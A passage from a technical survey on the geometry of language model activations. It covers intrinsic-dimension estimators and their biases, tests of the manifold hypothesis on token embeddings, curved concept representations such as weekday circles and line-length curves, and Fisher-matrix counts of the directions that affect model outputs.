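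None of these calculations uses the model's output. In the toy model with activations on a circle, every measure would give the same number if the later layers used y instead of x, or ignored the activation. A dimension estimate describes the occupied region, but finding the active directions within it requires a different experiment.

| Measure | What it estimates | Known bias | What it cannot show, besides any effect on the output |
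| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance threshold | Size of a flat space that holds a chosen share of the variance | Can far exceed the intrinsic dimension of a curved set; depends on the threshold | How many coordinates locate a point on a curved set |
| Participation ratio | Equivalent number of equal-variance directions | Curvature raises it; a few high-variance directions pull it down | Structure in low-variance directions |
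| Effective rank | The same, with small variances counting for more | Curvature and widespread noise raise it | Whether small variances are structure or noise |
| TwoNN | Local dimension at the distance of the two nearest neighbors | Noise raises it; usually too low in high dimensions | The cloud's shape at larger distances |
| Levina–Bickel | Local dimension out to the kth neighbor | Usually too low in high dimensions; plain averaging inflates it at small k | Differences between parts of the cloud, once pooled |
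| GRIDE | Local dimension between the (k/2)th and kth neighbors | Usually too low in high dimensions; curvature distorts it at large k | Whether a neighborhood covers one cluster or several |

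## How many dimensions do a language model's natural activations occupy?

Most published estimates are between 5 and 40 dimensions, for models whose activation spaces have hundreds or thousands. They come from nearest-neighbor estimators (TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and GRIDE), so they depend on the text, the token position and the size of the neighborhood used around each activation. The estimates replicate well, but there is serious disagreement about whether they measure dimension at all.

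### The estimates

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated the dimension of the activations in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with widths d from 768 to 2,048. In each model, the estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The TwoNN peaks ranged from 19.2 to 22.1 and the Levina–Bickel peaks from 23.1 to 29.8. Width made little difference. For example, GPT-2 XL is about twice as wide as the smallest GPT-2, but their TwoNN peaks were 20.2 and 19.2, respectively.

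Mabrok's small sample had about 1,800 activations per layer and included every token position in each passage. Activations from nearby positions share most of their context, so an activation's nearest neighbors may often come from its own passage. The estimate would then partly reflect how activations vary within a passage.

Most other researchers keep only the last token's activation, because only that position has access to the whole text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) did this for 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions and got estimates from 5 to 37. The rise and fall in the estimates was clear for the updates that the feed-forward parts add to the residual stream, while estimates for the residual stream itself changed more gradually. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the estimates at the last layer.

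Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, had already reported profiles with a similar peak in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* later found a peak in five language models with 32 layers each. In most of these models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20. The dimension estimates were on the order of 10, and halving or doubling the neighborhood size barely changed them.

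In the same paper, the estimates stayed low at every layer when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each corpus. Estimates from earlier training checkpoints of Pythia were also lower, with a less pronounced peak. So the peak depends on something the model learns and on input with the structure of real text.

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, replicated the peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three also had a second peak near the end. But the maximum estimate largely followed input length. It was highest for 100-word sequences, lower for 18-word sentences, and lowest for sentences of roughly 8 to 13 words. A model's estimated dimension is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the texts used to measure it.

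| Source | Models | Activations | Estimator | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mabrok | 6, widths 768 to 2,048 | Every token of Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 per layer | TwoNN, Levina–Bickel | Peaks of 19 to 22 and 23 to 30 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28, widths 768 to 4,096 | Last token of multiple-choice prompts | All three | 5 to 37 |
| *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase* | 5, width 4,096 | Last token of 20-token sequences from three corpora, 10,000 per sample | GRIDE, usually near the 32nd and 64th neighbors | Order of 10, mid-layer peak |
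| Baroni and colleagues | 6, widths above 3,500 | Last token of 100-word Wikipedia sequences, 10,000 per sample | TwoNN | Far below the width, mid-layer peak |

How the estimates change across layers depends on which activations are measured. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dimension of the last token's activations, recorded at every step while models generated text. These estimates fell with depth, often to below ten, instead of peaking in the middle layers. For the models' fixed vocabulary embeddings, the estimates stayed close to the full width. The low estimates therefore describe the activations that particular texts produce, not a limit built into the space.

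### How far short the estimates fall

Schulte and Rügamer tested two nearest-neighbor estimators, TwoNN and Levina–Bickel, on 5,000 points sampled uniformly from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbors did not remove the error, and the number of dimensions in the surrounding space hardly affected it.

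A rough calculation suggests that a cloud filling all 4,096 dimensions would not produce an estimate of 20, at least if it were evenly spread. For 10,000 points drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the squared distances from a typical point to the others average 2d = 8,192, with a standard deviation of √(6d) ≈ 157. The nearest neighbor's squared distance is almost four standard deviations below the average, and the second neighbor's is typically a quarter of a standard deviation above the nearest one's. The second neighbor is therefore only about 0.26% farther away than the nearest, which gives a TwoNN estimate of roughly 400, well above 20.

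That is too low by a factor of ten, but still far above anything in the table. For an evenly spread cloud, an estimate of 20 would mean a true dimension of perhaps 25. But real activations are not evenly spread, and a cloud with most of its variance in a few directions can get a low estimate even if it also varies slightly in thousands of others. The estimates therefore rule out activations that spread evenly across a high-dimensional space, but not slight variation in many directions.

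### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Researchers who know about this bias often compare layers and put less weight on the absolute numbers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the comparison fails too. Their argument uses Lipschitz maps. A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

so f never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Linear maps, the usual activation functions and normalization layers all have this property. Dot-product attention has it only when its inputs are bounded, which they are if the model starts from a finite vocabulary.

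The theorem concerns the pointwise dimension, which nearest-neighbor estimators target. If a layer f is Lipschitz with constant L, the pointwise dimension at f(x) is at most the pointwise dimension at x, for almost every x. The layer sends every activation within ρ of x to within Lρ of f(x), so the ball of radius Lρ around f(x) holds at least as large a share of the activations as the ball of radius ρ around x. If the share within ρ of x shrinks like ρ^m, the share within r of f(x) shrinks no faster than (r/L)^m, which is r^m times a constant. The constant does not affect the limit as r goes to 0, so the dimension at f(x) is at most m.

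Yet Schulte and Rügamer saw the usual rise in estimates in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension even in relative terms. Splitting the data into separate manifolds doesn't explain the rise, because the theorem applies to each one. In image classifiers, the estimates rose even within a single class of images.

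The theorem applies directly to an image classifier, where each layer's entire output is a function of the layer before. It is harder to apply to last-token activations, because attention also brings in information from earlier positions. If every text in a sample has the same length and ends in "of", the last-token activations are all the same point before the first layer, but they form a cloud after it because attention has mixed in the different contexts. The theorem still holds, since those contexts were already present at other positions, but it only limits the dimension of the last-token cloud to at most that of the activations at all positions together, which can be much higher.

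After the first few layers, the last-token activation almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so in principle it determines the next layer's activation. But this injectivity doesn't keep L small for the map between layers, because two prompts can have nearly identical activations at one layer and clearly different ones at the next.

The size of L matters because the theorem only describes a limit. For example, if points are scattered about a centimeter apart on a ribbon one meter long and one millimeter wide, they lie almost on a line, and an estimator gives a dimension close to 1. If a layer then stretches the width a thousandfold, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the true dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch. The higher estimate still reflects a real change, because the cloud is now wide in a direction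 where it was narrow.

### What "true dimension" can mean for text

More simply, the mid-layer rise in a language model cannot be a rise in true dimension because the true dimension is zero at every layer. Schulte and Rügamer prove this for any probability distribution over prompts of finite length. There are only countably many such prompts, so each one that can occur has some probability c > 0. A ball of radius r around its activation therefore contains at least a share c of the distribution, however small r is. Since ln c / ln r goes to 0 as r shrinks, the pointwise dimension is 0.

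This proof doesn't need the layers to be Lipschitz, or even continuous. But the true dimension is zero for trained and untrained models, and for real and shuffled text, so describing a model requires measuring something else.

One can treat the observed activations as samples from a continuum. Schulte and Rügamer find this natural for photographs, because light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it. They see no equivalent for text, because there is no smooth path from one token to the next. Mabrok nevertheless assumes that each layer's activations lie on a smooth, connected manifold. A low estimate of the dimension can't confirm that assumption, because clusters of points can also give low estimates.

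The other option is to define dimension over a range of distances, by how much the number of neighbors grows from one distance to a larger one. This is roughly what GRIDE estimates. The number makes sense for a finite set of points, and it can rise or fall between layers without violating any theorem. However, a cloud of points then no longer has a single dimension, because the result can change with the pair of neighbors used.

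### Why the estimates rise and fall

On this reading, the mid-layer peak reflects changes in the distances between an activation and its neighbors. Schulte and Rügamer found that, in early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbors and to those around the 64th grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios toward 1 and raises the dimension estimates. For example, if an activation's two nearest neighbors are at distances 1 and 1.1, TwoNN's formula gives about 10 dimensions. Adding 1 to both distances raises the result to about 20. In later layers, distant neighbors move away slightly faster than close ones, and the estimates fall.

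The activations get longer as the distances between neighbors grow, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely cause. Width doesn't explain the growth, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these three models. The angle between activations probably doesn't either, because their average cosine similarity stays nearly flat across layers, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

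Growth in length can't be the whole explanation, though, because doubling every activation doubles every distance and leaves their ratios unchanged. A layer has to change the cloud's shape to raise the estimate, for instance by adding variation in directions where the cloud was narrow, as with the ribbon.

Schulte and Rügamer's last measurement fits this account. They calculated the entropy of the variance shares, the logarithm of the effective rank, and found that it rose and fell across layers much as the dimension estimates did. Early layers seem to spread the variance over more directions, and later layers concentrate it again. This match is a correlation, and it need not hold for every cloud, because curvature can raise the effective rank far above the local dimension.

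### How vocabulary changes the answer

The choice of texts can matter as much as the choice of layer. When Osman and colleagues varied how many different nouns the texts ended with, the dimension estimate switched from measuring the clusters of single nouns to measuring the layout of the whole vocabulary.

We can find where it switches by counting neighbors. If N activations are spread equally over n nouns, each activation shares its noun with N/n − 1 others. GRIDE compares an activation's (k/2)th nearest neighbor with its kth. The kth neighbor can share the activation's noun only if k < N/n, so the switch begins at n = N/k. It is complete at n = 2N/k, when even the (k/2)th neighbor must have a different noun.

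Suppose N = 10,000 and k = 64. The switch then begins at about 156 nouns and is complete at about 313.

| Nouns | Activations per noun | Can the 32nd neighbor share the noun? | Can the 64th? | Smallest possible share of the 64 neighbors from other nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 400 | yes | yes | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | yes | yes | 0% |
| 250 | 40 | yes | no | 39% |
| 500 | 20 | no | no | 70% |
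| 2,500 | 4 | no | no | 95% |

Between 100 and 500 nouns, the estimate comes to describe something else, although nothing about the model has changed.

Osman and colleagues tested this on eight models, and the switch occurred at the point given by the formula, which has no fitted parameters. It also appeared with the Levina–Bickel estimator and with a mix of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words. Adding nouns lowered the estimate before the switch, probably because each noun's cluster became sparser, and raised it afterward until it leveled off.

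The formula also explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions. At k = 128, the switch begins at 78 words. The unmatched comparison used far more than 78 nouns but fewer than 78 prepositions, while the matched comparison used fewer than 78 of each.

Counting shows which neighbors are possible, but whether they share a word depends on how tight the clusters are. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbors had the same noun. By the last layers, that fraction fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the sets with the most nouns. Sets at the switch also showed a second, sharper peak in late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the estimator moving from one kind of neighborhood to the other. The late peaks that Baroni and colleagues saw on ordinary text may have a similar cause.

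Ordinary text probably produces both kinds of neighborhood, and a single estimate combines them. If a comma ends 5% of 10,000 sequences, it has 500 activations, enough for a neighborhood of 64 to stay within the comma's cluster. If a noun ends only three sequences, its neighborhoods contain mostly activations from other words. Multiple-choice prompts probably don't mix the two kinds, since they share a template and may all end in the same token. So the estimates from Joshi and colleagues and those from Wikipedia sequences may describe different things even when the numbers agree.

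Osman and colleagues found the mid-layer peak on both sides of the switch, so vocabulary alone doesn't produce it. Differences between kinds of text can also persist when the vocabulary matches. Baroni and colleagues built pairs of sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses. Both versions ended in the same verb, from a list of 65, so each sample of 10,000 activations had about 150 per verb. From around the mid-layer peak onward, the nested "that" sentences had the higher estimated dimension in all six models. In Qwen, the gap appeared considerably earlier.

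### Neighbors are not directions

An advantage of nearest-neighbor estimates over some linear counts is that they stay the same under the rotations that leave the model's behavior unchanged, because rotation preserves distances. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, found that parallel analysis, a standard way to choose the number of principal components, can select a different number after such a rotation. The method shuffles each coordinate's values separately and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds the level found in the shuffled data. Rotation doesn't affect the components' variance, but it changes the shuffled data. In one controlled test, the selected number changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

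An estimate of 20 means that, for these texts and at this distance, the number of neighbors around a typical activation grows as it would in a 20-dimensional space. The model can still use many more than 20 directions. Suppose a cloud consists of 200 clusters, one per word, and each cluster extends in 20 directions that no other cluster uses. A local estimator gives about 20, but the whole cloud extends in 4,000 directions. Keeping only 20 fixed directions for the whole cloud would lose nearly all of the variation within the clusters.

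The estimate doesn't count active directions either. A direction in which natural activations barely vary adds almost nothing to the distances between neighboring activations, but pushing an activation along it can still change what the model writes.

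## Do activations lie on smooth manifolds?

Activations as a whole probably don't lie on one smooth manifold, but some individual concepts trace smooth curves in activation space. These findings are compatible because the evidence against a single manifold comes from whole activation vectors, while researchers find the curves by isolating one concept and averaging or projecting away everything else.

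### Three versions of the hypothesis

An m-dimensional manifold looks, near every point, like a piece of flat m-dimensional space that has been smoothly bent and stretched. The surface of a sphere is a 2-dimensional manifold. A disc with a thread attached to its middle is not a manifold, because it has dimension 2 on the disc, dimension 1 on the thread, and no clear dimension where they meet.

The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension m is much smaller than the dimension d of the surrounding space. Mabrok assumes the strictest version, in which each layer has a single smooth, connected manifold with the same dimension everywhere.

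A weaker version allows a union of manifolds with different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer consider unions of separate pieces, an idea with some support from image data. In a stratified space, the pieces can also meet, as the disc and the thread do. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) hypothesizes that language model embeddings form such a space, whose pieces could correspond to subject areas or concepts.

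The weakest version of the manifold hypothesis requires only that most activations lie close to a low-dimensional set, so they can still vary slightly in all d dimensions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adopts a local form of this hypothesis, in which a smooth manifold approximates the data within each small neighborhood of related meanings.

A curve that bends enough can pass through any finite set of activations, so the single-manifold version of the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy unless it limits how sharply the manifold bends. This is usually measured by the reach, the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has reach 5, because its center is equally close to every point on it. A tightly folded sheet has a small reach.

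### The token-embedding test

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the single-manifold version of the hypothesis on token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. On an evenly filled m-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within distance r of a given token grows like r^m. A plot of the log of this count against log r is therefore a straight line with slope m, as long as r is below the manifold's reach.

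At each token, they tested three null hypotheses. The first is that the surrounding embeddings come from a manifold without an edge. The other two, one for small radii and one for large, are that the embeddings come from a "fiber bundle", which also allows some directions to be much shorter than others. For example, a long strip 2 cm wide has one short direction. Around a point on its center line, the area within distance r is πr² until r reaches 1 cm, and roughly 4r for large r, so the slope of log area against log r falls from 2 to 1.

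Robinson and colleagues prove that, in a fiber bundle, the slope can only fall as the radius grows, so a significant increase in slope rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis. Any significant change in slope, up or down, rejects the manifold hypothesis. The slope would increase, for example, around a point on the thread, where a small ball contains only thread and a larger one includes part of the disc. In GPT-2, the plot for "#" is straight with a slope of about 53. The plot for "$" bends at distances of 3.8 and 4.0, but neither bend is significant at the threshold of p = 0.001.

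| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fiber bundle rejections (small radii, large radii) | Median slope (small radii, large radii) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (0.14%) | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 (0.10%) | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 (0.12%) | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (0.11%) | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

The rejecting tokens include ordinary words ("chemist", "Hebrew"), word fragments ("aunder") and programming terms ("clojure"). About two-thirds of the rejecting tokens in GPT-2 can only start a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities, since "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb. These examples are only suggestive, because many other English words can also be either.

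One real exception is enough to rule out a single manifold with the assumed reach. However, at a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in 50,000 tests and 32 in 32,000, close to the observed counts. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, but if that correction doesn't cover the testing of every token, most of the rejections could be false positives. Multiplying each listed p-value by the number of tokens, a standard strict correction, would leave between one and three rejections per model at the 5% level. Llemma and Mistral share a vocabulary, but almost none of the tokens rejected in one model are rejected in the other. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, though false positives would also rarely fall on the same tokens in both models.

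A genuine rejection could mean that the set has a singularity, a point where it stops being a manifold, or that it is a smooth manifold that bends more sharply than the test allows. The second is possible because the researchers estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Uneven density can also change the slope, even on a flat manifold.

Density also complicates their other argument, that the local dimension varies too much for the tokens to lie on a single manifold. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius slopes runs from 20 to 531. A token with a few close neighbors gets a low slope, while an isolated token, with most of the vocabulary at nearly the same distance, gets a very high one. Llemma's median slope of 4,096 means that increasing the radius by 0.1% multiplies the number of tokens within it by about 60. The slopes are much lower at larger radii.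 *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) likewise reports that most Llemma tokens have two dimensions, one at small radii and one at larger radii.

### From embeddings to later layers

Token embeddings come from a fixed table and don't depend on context. To connect them to a model's behavior, Robinson and colleagues prove a theorem about typical transformers. Suppose the embeddings lie within a manifold of dimension b, the prompt has w tokens, and someone collects q output tokens, with 2wb/d < q ≤ w. Then the output contains a continuously deformed copy of the space of prompts, including its singularities. Continuous deformation can smooth a sharp bend, but it can't remove a point where a thread meets a disc. For Mistral 7B, with b = 48 and a prompt of 4,096 tokens, 97 output tokens are enough.

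The theorem assumes that the vocabulary is a sample from a continuous space. The actual tokens are isolated points, and for them a deformed copy only means that different prompts produce different activations. The theorem also doesn't limit how much a model can shrink the thread, so the thread could become too small to matter. It therefore doesn't establish that later activations are irregular at any scale researchers can measure.

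Mabrok argues that later layers organize activations into a smooth manifold. Curvature measurements in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters are consistent with this. But a smooth surface fitted to the noun clusters that Osman and colleagues found could include large unoccupied areas.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoided assuming a single surface. They described each activation as

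h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the center of region k, the ten columns of Wₖ are the region's main directions of variation, z holds the coordinates along them, and ε is noise in every coordinate. They fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations, at about one-third and two-thirds of the depth of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts. Others covered a whole theme, such as movies. With more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad. Larger themes, such as emotions, spanned several neighboring regions.

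This gives a workable description in which the main directions of variation differ from region to region. It doesn't determine which version of the hypothesis is right, because small flat patches can cover either a smooth curved surface or a set of separate clusters. It also doesn't measure the local dimension, since the researchers fixed the number of directions at ten to keep training practical.

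### Circles and curves for single concepts

Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that take more than one direction to represent. They call a multi-dimensional representation irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because each of its coordinates constrains the other. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They then grouped similar directions. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

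They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In these two models, they moved the starting day's activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle's two dimensions therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that the task needed. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle isn't by itself evidence that a model computes with it.

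Engels and colleagues also found that "very early" on a given day moves the activation toward the previous day, as if the circle represented continuous time. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighboring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Even when the day was uncertain, with prompts evenly split between two days, activations stayed near one or the other but moved 21–27% closer to the center.

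The seven separate weekday clusters fit the theory in Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They model a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two, and assume a continuous one-to-one map from values to unit vectors. This map turns an interval of values into an unbroken curve, a circle into a loop, and seven separate values into seven separate points.

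They also assume that, for values a small distance δ apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(δ²), where g is smooth, g(0) = 1 and g′(0) < 0. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so here it is about −2g′(0)δ². Each small step in the concept is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space. Because this ratio is the same for every step, distances along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept.

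Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were farther apart, so the spacing didn't match the number of years between them. When they measured distance in log(2019 − year) instead, using the year of GPT-2's release, they got a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because they chose the logarithm after the simpler distance had failed. Their other examples, colors and dates, come from a text-embedding model, and they did not intervene on any of these representations.

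Line breaking provides better evidence that a model uses a curve. To predict whether the next word fits on a line of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages trace a twisting curve of intrinsic dimension 1.

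When the researchers set the activations' components in this subspace to zero, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another test, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that character count and added the average for a different count. Doing this only within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

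A bent curve can store 150 counts in only a few dimensions while keeping the vectors at similar lengths. On a straight line, either the vectors would become very long or neighboring counts would be too close to distinguish, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curved shape also lets an attention head rotate the curve for the current count relative to the one for line width, so that the two match best when the line is almost full.

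Character counts are whole numbers, so the averages are 150 separate points. But linear classifiers trained to predict the count from single activations were typically off by about 5 characters, which suggests that the activations for neighboring counts overlap. So a continuous curve reasonably describes the counts, though not the weekdays.

### How smooth parts can form an irregular whole

A whole activation represents many concepts at once. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, describe it as a sum

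h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ

where each cⱼ is the direction of a concept present in the text, aⱼ > 0 is its strength, and each pᵣ is a point on a curved set, such as the character-count curve. Only a few of the possible concepts appear in any one sum.

Even without curved concepts, this produces a stratified set. If there are three concepts and only one can be present at a time, the possible activations form three rays from the origin. Each ray is smooth, but near the origin the set doesn't look like a line or a plane. When more concepts can be present at once, the rays become higher-dimensional pieces that meet along edges where a concept's strength falls to zero. With curved concepts, the set becomes a Minkowski sum, which contains every vector formed by adding one point from each component set.

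Gupta and colleagues' weekday data fit this description. In 16-word excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, almost enough to hide the clusters. The researchers then ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, so context mostly shifts all seven days together, as it would if each activation were the sum of a context vector and a weekday vector.

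Mackey and colleagues also trained a small network, with 16-dimensional activations, to add numbers modulo 53 and reproduce eight other inputs. It represented the addition with two circles, which span four dimensions, and used a separate eight-dimensional subspace for the other inputs. Large models probably can't keep all their concepts in separate subspaces like this, because they are thought to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions.

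If the sum is roughly right, the dimension of the occupied region varies from place to place. The local dimension is the number of concept directions present plus the dimensions of any curved concepts. It would be 11 for a text with ten concept directions and a character count, and 31 for a text with thirty directions and a character count. Noise or a coarser measuring scale would change both numbers.

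Whether an intermediate point has natural activations nearby also depends on the concept. The midpoint between the averages for 42 and 44 characters does, but the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday does not, although both lie on fitted curves. Steering along a fitted curve therefore requires checking that natural activations fill it. The directions that affect the output also vary with context. The six character-count dimensions affect it strongly near the end of a line and barely elsewhere.

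## How many directions affect the output?

At a single activation, about 3 to 130 directions typically account for most of the model's sensitivity, depending on the model and layer. But these directions differ from text to text, and over many texts they may span much of the activation space. Very few directions have exactly no effect, so every count depends on a cutoff or on how much weight it gives to small effects.

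### Exact and approximate null directions

Let z be the vector of scores that the model gives the tokens in its vocabulary before it converts those scores to probabilities. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the activation h. It has one row per token and one column per coordinate of h, so in Gemma-2-2B it is 256,000 × 2,304. Adding a small vector u to h changes z by about Ju.

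The null space of a matrix W contains every vector v with Wv = 0. If a layer reads the activation only through W, adding such a vector changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any function ψ, such as all the computation from one layer to the output. For a set X of activations, the behavioral null space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

The condition Jv = 0 is much weaker than membership in N(ψ, X), because it concerns one activation and an infinitely small step. Membership requires the whole change v to have no effect at every activation in X, so adding activations to X can only shrink the set. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Geometry* that a direction that is null at one point need not stay null along a finite path. Grant and colleagues call a change "dormant" if it has an effect in some contexts but not in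 others. In a small network they built by hand, one edit produces the intended class until a separate context value passes 0.75, and then the prediction switches to a third class.

GPT-2 has one exact null direction, which is the same for every text. Each attention and feed-forward part normalizes the activation before using it, and this normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect on any later layer or on the output. Llama and Gemma models use a normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, so they lack this null direction.

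Normalization also discards the length of its input, but this doesn't create another null direction at every layer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FishBack* that the residual stream carries the original vector past the normalization. If an activation becomes longer, the next layer adds the same update to a longer vector, so the direction of the sum changes.

*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that the number of independent directions that affect the output probabilities is at most the smaller of d and |V| − 1, where |V| is the vocabulary size. In Gemma-2-2B, this limit is d, so the vocabulary size doesn't force any null directions either. Directions with a very small effect are far more common than exact null directions, and measuring them requires a scale for effect size.

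### Measuring sensitivity in nats

A change in scores isn't always a change in behavior. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising the score of a very unlikely token barely changes them. The Fisher matrix takes both facts into account:

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the vector of output probabilities. The middle factor, the Fisher information of the output distribution, describes the effect of small changes in the scores. Multiplying by J on both sides "pulls it back" to the activation, so that F describes the effect of a small change u in h:

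KL(P(h)‖P(h + u)) ≈ ½uᵀFu.

The quantity uᵀFu is the variance of the score changes Ju, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero if u raises all scores equally, and large if u raises the scores of some likely tokens and lowers those of others.

The approximation has no linear term because the KL divergence is zero at u = 0 and never negative. For the same reason, the curvature of the later layers does not affect the second-order term. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the formula therefore gives this term exactly, even though it uses only first derivatives.

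F is a symmetric d × d matrix, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the output by about ½λt² nats, so a tolerance of ε nats allows a step of about √(2ε/λ). With ε = 0.01, that step is 0.1 when λ = 2 and 100 when λ = 0.000002.

In the three-dimensional toy model, only x affects the output, so F has one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. At (0.6, 0.8, 0), this eigenvalue is 0.23. By the formula, x can move by 0.30 either way, from 0.30 to 0.90, which is close to the exact tolerated range of 0.31 to 0.90. If p were 0.999, the eigenvalue would be only 0.001. So when the model is confident, every direction looks nearly inactive, even though a larger step could still change the answer.

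Cavanagh and colleagues tested how well Fisher matrices predict the effects of larger changes, using input embeddings instead of later activations. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by changing a single token. In Qwen3-0.6B, the straight-line distance between two prompts' embeddings had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the KL divergence between the outputs. A distance that used the Fisher matrix at points along the line between the prompts had a correlation of 0.84. So the matrix helps predict the effects of more than tiny changes, at least when researchers recompute it along the line.

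### Counts at single activations

Wang and colleagues computed F exactly for GPT-2 small, at 100 contexts per layer. The eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. At layer 3, the largest eigenvalue was typically 95 million times the smallest. If the quadratic formula held at every distance, a step along the least sensitive direction would have to be almost 10,000 times as long as a step along the most sensitive one to have the same effect.

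Depending on the cutoff, the count could therefore be almost any number up to 768. Wang and colleagues instead used the effective rank of the eigenvalues, which weights each direction by its share of the total sensitivity.

| Model and width | Layer | Median effective rank | Middle half of contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, 768 | 3 | 18 | 14 to 25 |
| | 6 | 29 | 21 to 42 |
| | 9 | 117 | 39 to 152 |
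| | 11 | 131 | 52 to 154 |
| Llama-3-8B, 4,096 | 8 | 4.3 | 2.6 to 7.7 |
| | 16 | 5.6 | 2.9 to 11.2 |
| | 24 | 4.5 | 2.6 to 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4,096 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.1 to 5.1 |
| | 18 | 4.5 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| | 27 | 6.1 | 2.9 to 9.7 |

The early layers of GPT-2 small probably have lower counts because more computation lies between them and the output. If F is one layer's Fisher matrix and A is the Jacobian of that layer's activation with respect to the previous layer's, then the previous layer's Fisher matrix is AᵀFA. Each layer can stretch some directions and shrink others, and these effects can compound.

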